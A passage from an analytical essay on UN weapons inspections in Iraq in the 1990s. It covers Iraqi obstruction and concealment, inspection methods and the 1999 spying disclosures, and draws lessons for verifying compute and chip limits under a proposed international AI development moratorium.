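| Nuclear equipment, June 1991 | Warning of "severe consequences" | Under two weeks | The calutrons and the right to stop vehicles | A short delay |
| Baghdad parking lot, September 1991 | Council president threatens enforcement | Four days | Release with the second set of documents | Some documents seized from the team |
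| Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992 | Council members threaten force | 17 days or more | A search of the building | Time to remove files |
| Flight ban, January 1993 | Air and missile strikes | About two weeks | Flights resume | No concession on access |
| Irrigation ministry and Guard barracks, March 1996 | Council protest without a threat | Up to 18 hours a site | Entry, for only part of the team at the ministry | Time to destroy papers |
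| Guard bases, June 1996 | Council demand without a threat | Under two weeks | A promise of access to all sites | Special procedures for "sensitive" sites |
| American staff, October–November 1997 | Council warning and travel ban | About three weeks | Return of the full staff | Russian support for ending sanctions |
| Presidential sites, autumn 1997 to April 1998 | American-led strikes seem imminent | About six months | Entry to all eight sites | Diplomatic observers and weeks to clear the buildings |

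### Did threats work?

On one reading of this record, threats worked whenever the Security Council was united. Trevan came close to this view in an article in Dawn, arguing that Iraq only ever accepted inspections because of the threat of military action, and that division among the outside powers was the hardest problem for inspectors.

The confrontations of 1991 and 1992 fit this reading, but several later ones do not. The Council voted unanimously in June 1996 and again in June 1997, when it condemned further refusals and suspended its regular reviews of sanctions. Iraq kept blocking access to sites after both votes. In January 1993 and February 1998, governments disagreed about using force, but Iraq still gave way to the few that were willing to use it.

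An episode in October 1994 supports the same conclusion. Iraq demanded an end to the oil embargo, threatened to stop cooperating with UNSCOM and moved elite troops toward Kuwait. The United States rushed forces to the region. According to Prados, Iraq announced on 10 October that it was pulling its troops back, five days before the Council unanimously demanded that it do so.

A believable threat from a state able to carry it out therefore seems to have mattered more than a unanimous vote, though the cases are too few to prove this, and in 1991 Iraq faced both. Council unity probably affected the terms of entry. In 1991 Iraq had nobody on the Council to bargain through and won no lasting concession, but by 1998 it could obtain special rules.

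Another reading is that each settlement secured entry by narrowing the inspectors' rights. In *Disarming Iraq*, a Heritage Foundation paper that argued for threatening Iraq with war, Phillips (2002) writes that renegotiation had "watered down" the original inspections. The 1996 and 1998 settlements did narrow the inspectors' rights, but the 1991 standoffs left inspectors with clearer rights to stop vehicles and fly helicopters.

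Phillips also overstates what Annan conceded. He claims that Iraq could designate new presidential sites at any time, but the memorandum lists eight and puts every other place under UNSCOM's existing procedures. But those procedures presumably included the rules for sensitive sites, and Iraq could declare a site sensitive on the spot. It did so at three places on one day in January 1998, then let the inspectors in later that day.

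Refusing entry most reliably gained Iraq time. Inspectors eventually entered the Ministry of Agriculture, the irrigation ministry and the palaces, but only after Iraq had had a chance to clear the rooms, so a refusal could succeed even if it ended in full access. Iraq also rarely suffered much for the delay, because the threat usually lapsed once it let inspectors in. If only continued refusal is punished, a government has little reason not to refuse for a day or two. To protect evidence, the penalty would have to apply to the delay itself, which would mean being ready to bomb a country, or at least tighten sanctions, over an 18-hour delay at a ministry.

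### How the Council divided

The Council's language weakened well before Iraq expelled the Americans. The Council found Iraq in material breach seven times between 1991 and June 1993, then stopped using the phrase for the rest of the decade. In October 1994 it held Iraq "fully responsible for the serious consequences" of disobeying, but did not say that any would follow. In March 1996 it expressed "growing concern", which Saiontz contrasts with the "grave concern" of earlier years.

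Disagreement over force was part of the reason. The Council never met to discuss the strikes of January 1993. Russia, Italy and Denmark privately expressed concern, and even Britain and France, which took part in the campaign, reportedly thought the American attack on the factory complex was too harsh. In September 1996 the United States fired missiles at southern Iraq after Iraqi troops entered the Kurdish city of Irbil in the north. Britain supported the attack, Russia and China criticized it, and France withheld support. Prados suggests that the lack of allied support may have encouraged Iraq to mount more serious challenges.

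Governments also disagreed about the purpose of the pressure. The Middle East research group MERIP links the loss of consensus to the growing human toll of sanctions, inspections that had come to look political, and an American shift toward regime change. The permanent members still disagreed about whether disarmament alone should end the oil embargo, and they argued about it again in each new crisis over access.

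Russia and France also had financial reasons to want sanctions lifted. According to Phillips, Iraq owed Russia about $8 billion in Soviet-era loans, Russian firms had signed more than $4 billion in deals since 1996, and Iraq tempted both countries with oil contracts. This doesn't show that commercial interest drove their votes, because paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 also supported their position.

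The inspectors' success may have helped weaken the Security Council's support for them. Early in 1997 the Washington Institute reported that the Council had grown complacent because inspections and monitoring seemed to have the situation under control. That January Iraq refused several fairly minor requests from UNSCOM, each time citing the Council's lack of support for the inspectors.

### Challenge inspections in the draft agreement

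An AI moratorium would need a way into sites that a government had not declared. Article X(3) of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows a challenge inspection of a suspected site if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. Any member may request one, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The country concerned must then open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the one that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

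Iraq did a good deal of damage in less than 24 hours. Searching vehicles would make it harder to smuggle out chips, but it would not stop anyone inside from deleting files. The real warning could be longer, because the notice period starts only when the Executive Council calls for the inspection. If the accuser first uses the draft's dispute procedure, the accused government has five days to explain itself before the matter goes to the Council. Under UNSCOM's rules, Iraq got no such warning, although in practice it insisted on 15 hours' notice for helicopter flights to distant sites so that its air defenses could stand down.

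Letting every member approve inspectors would give each one the power to reject them, which Iraq tried to seize in October 1997. The Technical Body would keep lists of approved inspectors, so most arguments about nationality would take place before a crisis. But the article does not specify whether a government could remove names from its list once a crisis had begun. The article could prevent this by freezing each list for a year at a time and requiring each government to approve a minimum number of people.

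The annual cap could matter a lot for hidden data centers, but it matters less for declared ones, which would be under continuous monitoring anyway. Suppose a country has 100 equally suspicious buildings, one of which contains a forbidden cluster. Twenty inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it. If the project moved at random every year, three years of inspections would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). Better intelligence would improve those odds, and decoys would worsen them. By comparison, UNSCOM had no cap and, according to Phillips, carried out 260 inspections, or roughly 35 a year, in a much smaller country.

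The consensus rule is the most serious weakness. Nothing in Article X requires an Executive Council member to step aside when the suspected site is its own, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or of an ally. If the Executive Council later admitted more members, each would gain the same power. In the 1990s, UNSCOM chose its sites without a Security Council vote, and divisions in the Security Council hurt it only after Iraq had refused access. Under the draft agreement, divisions in the Executive Council could prevent inspectors from setting out at all.

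Scher and colleagues provide other checks between the United States and China. Each would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both. If China vetoed an inspection of a Chinese site, the United States would at least know that China had something to explain, and could then take Protective Actions on its own. But attacking a nuclear power's data center would be far more dangerous than inspecting it, so the veto would remove a moderate option and leave mostly bad ones.

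The draft agreement reverses the voting rule of its model, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the draft agreement, a single vote can stop an inspection if it comes from a country with a veto.

The convention's stronger rule has barely been tested, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that governments do not invoke such rights when the violator has a great power as its patron. They make the point in passing and cite no cases, but it is plausible. A government that asks for an inspection has to accuse another state in public, risk its relations with that state's protector, and perhaps reveal how it got its information.

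The accusation behind an inspection may also be wrong, or come too late. After 1995 inspectors in Iraq made few new weapons finds. Iraq cited this as evidence that nothing was left, while Trevan believed Iraq had become better at hiding things. A challenge inspection that finds an empty building could embarrass the accuser and make the next request harder, even if the accusation was true.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in monitoring data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to name a suspect. Unusual electricity use or chip shipments, for example, could prompt an inspection. This would help only if the trigger also bypassed the Executive Council. Under the draft, the Technical Body's analysis can lead the Council to consider an inspection, but either founding member can still block the inspection.

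Adopting the convention's voting rule would be simpler. An inspection could go ahead unless every member of the Executive Council objected, so neither the United States nor China could alone block an inspection of itself or an ally. Both would give up a veto over foreign inspectors on their own soil, which they may well refuse to do. Both have already accepted a similar rule for chemical weapons, but neither has yet had to open a site under it.

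## Finding what has been hidden

After 1992, inspectors who entered suspect buildings in Iraq often found nothing banned. They exposed the biological weapons program mainly by tracing purchases of laboratory supplies, and they got their largest haul of documents only after one of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law fled the country. Inspectors needed access for most of this work, but they found fairly little through access alone.

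### How Iraq hid its programs

Iraq later acknowledged that in 1991 it had decided to limit its declarations so it could keep substantial weapons and capabilities, according to an UNSCOM report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999). When inspectors found something, Iraq would admit to that much and insist its account was now complete. Tucker calls this "cheat and retreat". Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and wrote their declarations to match, so the declarations gradually came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. The inspectors eventually stopped telling Iraq everything they had learned.

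Even false declarations could be useful. Iraq claimed at first that only ten scientists had worked on biological warfare, all on defense. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had named top officials and technical staff but hardly anyone in between, and inferred that it was hiding senior scientists. UNSCOM eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the program.

Some false figures were harder to spot because they were too high, and inspectors naturally look for weapons that a government has left off its list. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles the year before, but the true number was 83. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq had inflated the total to hide that it was making its own engines for Scud-type missiles.

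Iraq also destroyed or moved physical evidence. Before the first IAEA team arrived at the Tuwaitha nuclear center, Iraq razed the building where it had tested calutrons and covered the site with dirt. Two weeks before a biological weapons inspection team visited the laboratory at Salman Pak in August 1991, Iraq tore down several buildings, crushed a steel chamber for testing aerosols and dumped it several kilometers away. It also removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant and shuttled them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

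Iraq gave documents special protection. In the summer of 1991 a "high authority" ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their most important papers. Iraq's special security organizations then collected the papers without written orders or receipts. Inspectors later wanted to enter the bases of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards partly to look for such papers.

Iraq invented civilian uses for factories it could not hide. It described the uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya as a place for testing transformers. It claimed that Al Hakam, a plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad, made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. But the pesticide line had a dryer that produced particles too fine to settle on crops and fine enough for people to inhale. The United Nations (1995) also noted that Iraq had built the plant in great secrecy, let no foreign contractor visit, and given false information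 about where it would install an imported fermenter. It added that the original design included expensive air filters that an animal feed plant would not need.

According to Tucker, many inspectors nonetheless concluded that nobody could have made germ weapons at Al Hakam, because the plant lacked the containment to protect its own workers. Iraq later admitted making thousands of liters of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there. The inspectors had wrongly assumed that Iraq cared as much about worker safety as a Western government would. Tucker's account may not conflict with the UN's description of costly filters, since the UN was describing the original design and Iraq may not have built everything in it.

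Iraq had a good idea of what satellites could see, because the United States had shared satellite imagery with it during the Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988. Tarmiya had no security fence, since it lay inside a larger military zone, and no visible power supply, since its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. Western analysts therefore took it for an unimportant site. Few would have recognized the equipment anyway, because calutrons were a 1940s technology that other countries had abandoned.

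Iraqi intelligence also spied on the inspectors, bugging their hotel rooms and offices, tapping their telephones and placing agents in UNSCOM's Baghdad operation. When Ekéus met the defector Hussein Kamel in Jordan in August 1995, Kamel recognized Ekéus's interpreter as a spy he had planted. UNSCOM eventually set up secure rooms and restricted the circulation of its reports. Tucker attributes the delay partly to the culture of the United Nations, which favors the open exchange of information.

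### How the inspectors searched

Before a surprise visit, inspectors studied a map of the site drawn from aerial photographs. They then took a roundabout route so that their Iraqi escorts could not guess the destination. At the site, they told the workers to stay, and helicopters watched the perimeter for anything leaving. The first surprise visits exposed much of the nuclear and missile programs. Later ones found much less, partly because Iraqi spies learned of some targets in advance and partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991.

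Inspectors took samples of air, soil and equipment for chemical and biological analysis. By early 1995 they had a laboratory in Baghdad and automatic air samplers at eight chemical sites. Samples could contradict a declaration years after the event. Iraq said the special missile warheads it had destroyed in 1991 had never held chemical agents, but laboratories working for UNSCOM found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on fragments inspectors had dug up.

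Interviews at factories produced little. Iraqi escorts filmed them, and inspectors could usually speak to only a few senior employees. UNSCOM did better by questioning the same weapons scientists over several years and pressing them on contradictions in their earlier statements.

Documents were the best evidence, and Iraq fought hardest to keep them. In July 1998 an inspection team found a paper listing the chemical munitions that Iraq had used in the 1980s. The figures implied that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, leaving those bombs unaccounted for. Iraqi officials took the paper from the chief inspector and refused to return it.

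UNSCOM had three helicopters and the American U-2 for aerial surveillance. It chose what the U-2 photographed and could keep the film, but it could not keep American satellite photographs. By October 1995 the U-2 had flown 269 missions. Inspectors mostly used overhead pictures to decide where to look, and the pictures could be misleading on their own. In July 1991 American satellites photographed what looked like undeclared Scud missiles at a military base. Inspectors went there and found decoys, which they destroyed so that nobody would count them as missiles again.

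UNSCOM installed cameras at declared factories and put tamper-proof tags on important machines. By late 1995 it had more than 40 cameras at 16 missile plants. In April 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq to stop using some equipment bought for banned missiles and to prepare it for destruction, but the cameras showed staff still running it. Iraq stalled, then destroyed the equipment by the end of July. This was a clear success, but cameras were useful only at sites the inspectors already knew about.

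UNSCOM also traced what Iraq had bought abroad by asking governments and suppliers for their records, which had the great advantage that Iraq could not destroy them. Iraq had anticipated such tracing too. It bought through shell companies, and it ordered the giant magnets for its calutrons from a European foundry as rough castings, which an Iraqi factory then finished. In January 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to reply.

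### The missing growth media

Growth media are nutrient mixtures for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, while a germ weapons program needs them in bulk. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988. Iraq said the media were for hospitals.

UNSCOM drew up a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it can account for. The figures come from the United Nations' report of April 1995.

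| Growth media | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported by the purchasing agency in 1988 | nearly 39 |
| Found in storage in Iraq | about 22 |
| Unaccounted for | about 17 |
| Total hospital use per year, as declared by Iraq | under 0.2 |

At the declared rate, Iraqi hospitals would have needed almost two centuries to use up the shipment, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. Even if hospitals had used only this shipment for five years, they would have consumed less than one tonne, leaving at least 16 tonnes unexplained.

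The packaging was also wrong for hospitals. Media spoil quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy them in packs of a kilogram or less, but these had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The shipment also left out the types that hospitals used most, and those it included were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

Iraq called the order a one-time mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth media to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to any region that escaped the riots. Iraq had not replaced the media these hospitals supposedly lost, although it had plenty in storage. It produced documents to support part of the story, then admitted it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM also found evidence of more purchases in large packages in 1989 and 1990, which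 undermined the claim of a single mistake.

In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of these materials to make biological weapons. According to Tucker, the warning helped persuade the Council to keep sanctions in place despite pressure from France and Russia to lift them.

Iraq still tried to get something in return for a confession. In late May, Tariq Aziz told Ekéus that Iraq would address the biological question if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile files closed and the IAEA closed the nuclear one. Ekéus would not go that far, but he reported in June that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was complete. Aziz decided that this was positive enough, and on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had had an offensive biological weapons program, though it denied putting the agents into weapons. Iraq could no longer defend its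 old story because of the missing media, but the timing suggests that it also confessed in the hope of ending the oil embargo.

A material balance can show that a government is lying, but a government that knows the size of the gap can invent an account to fit it. Iraq now knew exactly how much it had to explain. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the figures for agent production and media use in its draft declaration that July so that they would add up to the missing amount.

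### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

On 17 July Saddam Hussein threatened to end cooperation unless the Council moved toward lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister then set a deadline of 31 August. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, left Baghdad for Jordan. A week later Aziz withdrew the deadline.

The Iraqi government invited Ekéus back and told him on 17 August that Kamel had hidden information from the inspectors without the senior leadership's knowledge. It then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War. On 20 August, as he was about to leave, Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had still not given him a single document to support its account. Soon afterward, an Iraqi general asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that the general said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house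 there, Ekéus's team found boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with videotapes, computer disks and banned weapons parts. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear program.

Iraq said that Kamel alone had been responsible and that it would now cooperate fully. UNSCOM did not believe this, and with good reason. The security organizations had collected papers from many sites in 1991, and Kamel could hardly have hidden that operation from the rest of the leadership. The boxes also lacked the defense ministry's archives and the headquarters records of the agency that ran Iraq's arms industry. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had handed over only some of the documents and kept the rest.

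The papers also embarrassed UNSCOM. In March 1995 Iraq had declared that it made VX only on a laboratory scale, and only in 1987 and 1988. The new evidence showed that the work had begun by May 1985, continued until December 1990 and reached an industrial scale. Ekéus's favorable report of June 1995 had therefore been premature. UNSCOM later wrote that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that it had generally reached its earlier positive findings by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

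From then on, UNSCOM put much more effort into finding documents and investigating the concealment itself. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes this as a shift from checking declarations to forensic work. The same account also finds, from interviews with Kamel and other senior Iraqis, that inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting its programs. Iraq secretly continued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped them once permanent monitoring was running.

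### What the inspectors destroyed

Iraq declared that it had made or bought more than 200,000 filled and unfilled chemical and biological munitions over the life of its programs, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Iraq used many of them in the 1980s. By 1996, Tucker writes, the inspectors had overseen the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and of key factories in all four weapons programs. That year the United Nations (1996) described the quantities still missing as "relatively minor, but highly significant".

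The Council on Foreign Relations judged that inspectors destroyed more of these weapons than the coalition did in the 1991 war. The biological program is the clearest example. Several important buildings at Salman Pak survived the bombing undamaged, and Al Hakam was still standing in June 1996, when UNSCOM blew it up. By Iraq's account, all 166 biological bombs and 25 warheads survived the war at four sites. But the inspectors did not destroy those weapons either. Iraq said it had destroyed them itself in mid-1991, before UNSCOM knew they existed.

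Bombing also made the inspectors' later work harder, because it gave Iraq an excuse for anything it could not show them. UNSCOM asked about four machines at Salman Pak that could fill containers with bacterial agent. Iraq replied that bombs had destroyed them, but it could show no scrap and had previously said that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the air war began.

### What an AI inspectorate could count

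AI chips are in several ways easier to count than growth media. Each chip can carry a serial number, chips are not consumed in use, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because they are physical objects.

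Under Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country's register of chip clusters would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so a government could not blame a shortage on breakdowns, or on bombing as Iraq did.

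The inspectorate could then calculate how many chips were missing by taking the number ever made and subtracting those that were registered, certified as destroyed, or legally held in small unregistered groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends a similar approach, in which chips are tracked from the factory onward so that verification does not rely on finding secret data centers. Inspectors would count chips on site and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

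The opening inventory is the hard part, because companies sold large numbers of chips before anyone was keeping such a register. If the true total is 10 million chips and sales records are 99% accurate, the records could be off by 100,000 chips, enough for a very large secret data center. Iraq could not account for 44% of its growth media, a gap far too big to blame on bad bookkeeping, but bad bookkeeping might explain a 1% gap in the chip count. The legal small clusters would add to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues considered formal registration of every significant chip sale but left it out, partly because they expect few loose chips. Registration would burden ordinary owners, but without it the chip count could never be fully reconciled.

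Inspectors could also look for the data centers themselves. The table combines Scher and colleagues' rough estimates of how easy the centers would be to find with the time each cluster would need for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's upper limit. The times again assume that H100 chips run at half their peak speed.

| Chips in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
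|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | May be quite difficult below this size | About 4 months |
| 16 | Difficult | About 2 years |

The largest data centers can be detected by their size and their demand for electricity. As Tarmiya showed, a power supply helps inspectors only if someone connects it to the right building, though the largest AI sites use far more power than Tarmiya's substation could have supplied. A hundred chips, the smallest cluster in the table, would cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices, which almost any government could afford. They could finish a forbidden run in about four months, whereas UNSCOM needed four years to get an admission about biological weapons.

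This does not mean that a hundred hidden chips could produce a superintelligence, since developers had already trained dozens of models above the limit by mid-2025. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than thirty years. Small hidden clusters become dangerous mainly if many work together, or if better algorithms reduce the computation required. Scher and Thiergart take the first possibility seriously because advances in distributed training could let scattered sites work as a single cluster.

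Finding a data center would also not show what it was being used for. Like Al Hakam, it could have a legitimate use and a forbidden one, since the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. Harack and colleagues write that outside observation can show the broad outline of a country's investment in chips and power but not the details of its computing. They judge that rules on data center computing cannot be verified today, but probably could be after about five years of serious work. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about starting soon, largely because they would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how much access governments would tolerate. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that governments will want to protect military and intelligence secrets held in the same buildings, which seems realistic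 for the United States and China.

Research is much harder to count than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, Scher's colleague at MIRI, of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of these techniques with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the draft's limit for an unregistered cluster, so a team could do such work on chips it never had to declare. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

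Inspectors also cannot draw up a material balance for a model's numerical weights. Such a balance works because a tonne of growth media in one warehouse cannot also be in another. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so even a complete inventory of the originals would not show whether copies exist. Developers have also published the weights of many powerful models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these, and try only to prevent large-scale further training.

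An inspectorate could still catch illicit research when somebody tried to use it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. If the researchers used a registered data center, inspectors could review the training code for methods that nobody had published before the halt. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared computing and known methods do not explain. Scher cautions that such tests could only prompt further investigation, because nobody can yet reliably predict how capable a model a training run will produce. Neither check would work on a secret data center large enough for the whole project, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

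For finding secret projects, Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering, and suggests rewards for informants and asylum for their families. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems, so inspectors could keep track of many of them and notice if some disappeared, much as UNSCOM noticed the missing middle managers. But AI companies are working to automate AI research. A secret project that relied on AI systems would need fewer scientists, so it would be less likely to produce a defector like Hussein Kamel.

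## Using national intelligence without losing neutrality

UNSCOM had no satellites or agents of its own, and Iraqi defectors took their secrets to governments rather than to the United Nations. UNSCOM therefore relied on national intelligence agencies, especially American ones, for much of what it knew about a site before inspectors arrived. The agencies expected something in return, and the American ones eventually took more than UNSCOM had agreed to give.

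### What governments gave and what they wanted

Ekéus wrote in a chapter of the 2002 Carnegie collection that UNSCOM's own inspections produced most of its information, but that it could not have managed without intelligence from governments. More than 30 governments supplied some, and fewer than five did so regularly.

The governments that gave UNSCOM intelligence wanted to know that their secrets were safe. UNSCOM put first a Canadian and then a Briton in charge of its information. Both had worked in military intelligence at home, and the main providers of intelligence trusted them. Governments would discuss companies that had sold equipment to Iraq only if UNSCOM kept the details from every other government, including their allies.

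The intelligence agencies also expected feedback. An agency that passed on a defector's story about a hidden laboratory wanted to hear what the inspectors had found there, because that helped it judge the defector. Ekéus thought this exchange was essential.

For the U-2 flights, the United States provided the plane and pilot, and UNSCOM gave Iraq 24 hours' notice of where the plane would enter and leave its airspace. One type of camera took detailed pictures of chosen sites, and another swept large areas for new buildings, roads and power lines. UNSCOM had only two photo interpreters, so Israeli interpreters helped under an arrangement with Washington. Their involvement was awkward for a neutral body because Iraq had fired missiles at Israel during the Gulf War.

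The flights could expose a lie quickly. Butler gave an example in an interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*. As inspectors approached a suspected weapons store, about a hundred trucks with Republican Guard markings left for the open desert, where the U-2 photographed them. When UNSCOM asked about the trucks, Iraq said there had been none.

### The listening operation

In 1996 UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi radio traffic, hoping to catch Iraq moving hidden items out of the inspectors' way. Inspectors carried commercial equipment into the country and recorded the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. They delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, as Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*.

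Ritter, the inspector whom Iraq had accused of spying in January 1998, insisted that the United Nations ran this operation, and Ekéus agreed. Ritter said his team threw away anything that concerned Saddam Hussein's personal safety. But in a January 1999 news story archived by Global Policy Forum, he said that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to drop out in March 1998 and had taken over in April with Butler's approval. UNSCOM had once held the recordings itself. By July the system was largely automatic. It sent its data by satellite to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, which passed some of it back to UNSCOM, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in the Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*.

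On 2 March 1999, The Washington Post reported a second operation. In 1996, American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad. According to the Post's account, as summarized in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units.

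| | Inspectors' recordings, 1996–97 | Automated system, 1998 | Antennas in the camera relay, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Security forces' coded radio | Encrypted communications of the leadership | Military microwave links |
| Who analyzed it | Britain, Israel and the US | The US | The US |
| UNSCOM's part | Ran it | Approved it and received some of the results | Knew nothing of it, according to the Post |

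### The disclosures of 1999

On 6 January 1999, three weeks after the bombing of Iraq, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. Citing sources in Annan's office, they reported that this had helped the United States choose targets for the bombing. Butler, quoted by RFE/RL, answered, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!"

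American officials confirmed installing listening equipment at UNSCOM's request and said they had given Butler and Duelfer the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), officials call what they learned a byproduct of the inspectors' work and deny that they and UNSCOM had spied together to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

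Ritter went further in a forthcoming book, which Shenon (1999) described in The New York Times. He wrote that the CIA had begun placing its people on inspection teams in 1992, and that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with one team during an attempted coup in June 1996. He did not document all of this, and Butler accused him of describing conversations that never took place. In a talk reported by the Washington Institute that March, Ritter said the United States had "perverted the UNSCOM process". He admitted that such disclosures helped Saddam Hussein, but said lying about American policy did too.

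The White House gave a narrow response to the March story. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the spokesman David Leavy says that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM was used for "regime-change activities". His statement does not cover intelligence gathered without UNSCOM's knowledge, or the use of intelligence to choose bombing targets. He declined to comment on whether information had been withheld from UNSCOM.

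Both former heads of UNSCOM later accepted that something improper had probably happened. Ekéus wrote in 2002 that "clumsy efforts" to use the listening system for other purposes had harmed UNSCOM's credibility and gained the culprit nothing of value. Butler told Scoblic that people had credibly argued that someone might have added an extra circuit to UNSCOM's equipment, though he didn't know of one. He also knew that staff from countries other than the United States were leaking reports to their governments, and he thought Russia's outrage was insincere.

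Butler said he had approved less intelligence assistance in 1998 than UNSCOM had used in the previous two years. Ritter's account of an American takeover could still be true, because UNSCOM could have run fewer operations while losing control of the most sensitive one.

Within days, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cited diplomats who said UNSCOM was less likely to survive. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. In the Carnegie collection, Cirincione writes that UNSCOM eventually lost the Council's support because of its special relationship with Washington and the reports of spying. That probably overstates the effect of the spying. Iraq had already ended the inspections, the Council had been arguing over sanctions for years, and the bombing had angered Russia, France and China. But the disclosures made it much harder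 to insist that Iraq take UNSCOM back.

### A complaint that was true and useful

The guards who hid weapons documents also protected Saddam Hussein. Anyone listening for orders to move the documents would therefore also learn how the guards communicated and where they were based, which an air force planning to attack them would need to know. UNSCOM could not collect only the messages about weapons, because someone had to decode the messages before anyone could tell which those were. Once the United States did the decoding, it could read all the intercepted messages.

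Iraq therefore had a real grievance. Spying raised C, the cost of complying in the earlier inequality, because admitting inspectors could expose the leadership to attack.

But spying cannot explain why Iraq began to deceive the inspectors, because the deception began five years before the listening did and well before the earliest CIA involvement that Ritter alleged. Iraq also mixed the true charge with absurd ones, such as a claim Butler read in July 1999 that the UN had planted germs to infect the population. The real abuse made it easier for Iraq to present seven years of obstruction as self-defense.

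### What UNMOVIC changed

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and still employed them as civil servants, while the UN paid for their travel and daily expenses. The UN panel that reviewed Iraqi disarmament in March 1999 wanted more staff employed directly by the UN. It also wanted relations with intelligence agencies to be "one-way only", although inspectors could still talk to them to clarify a tip (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established*).

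Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA until 1997, took charge of UNMOVIC in March 2000 and put these ideas into practice. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, he explains that one officer would receive all intelligence, and that only he and that officer would be sure to see it. The supplier would decide whether inspectors could act on it. UNMOVIC would tell agencies what it was looking for but give them nothing in return, and Blix promised to throw out anyone who was also working for another agency. UNMOVIC also sent its teams through Cyprus rather than the American base in Bahrain where UNSCOM had briefed its inspectors.

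Critics thought these rules would leave the inspectors uninformed. Mathews argued in 2002 that agencies would not keep supplying information without hearing whether it was any good, and she wanted a confidential two-way exchange. A Washington Institute policy forum report warned that the Council had limited UNMOVIC's independence and would supervise its chairman more closely than it supervised Iraq. Some Council members were also pressing Blix to exclude experienced inspectors. Blix wanted to retain some of them, but at least two-thirds of UNSCOM's staff had already left, mostly because there was no work for them in Iraq.

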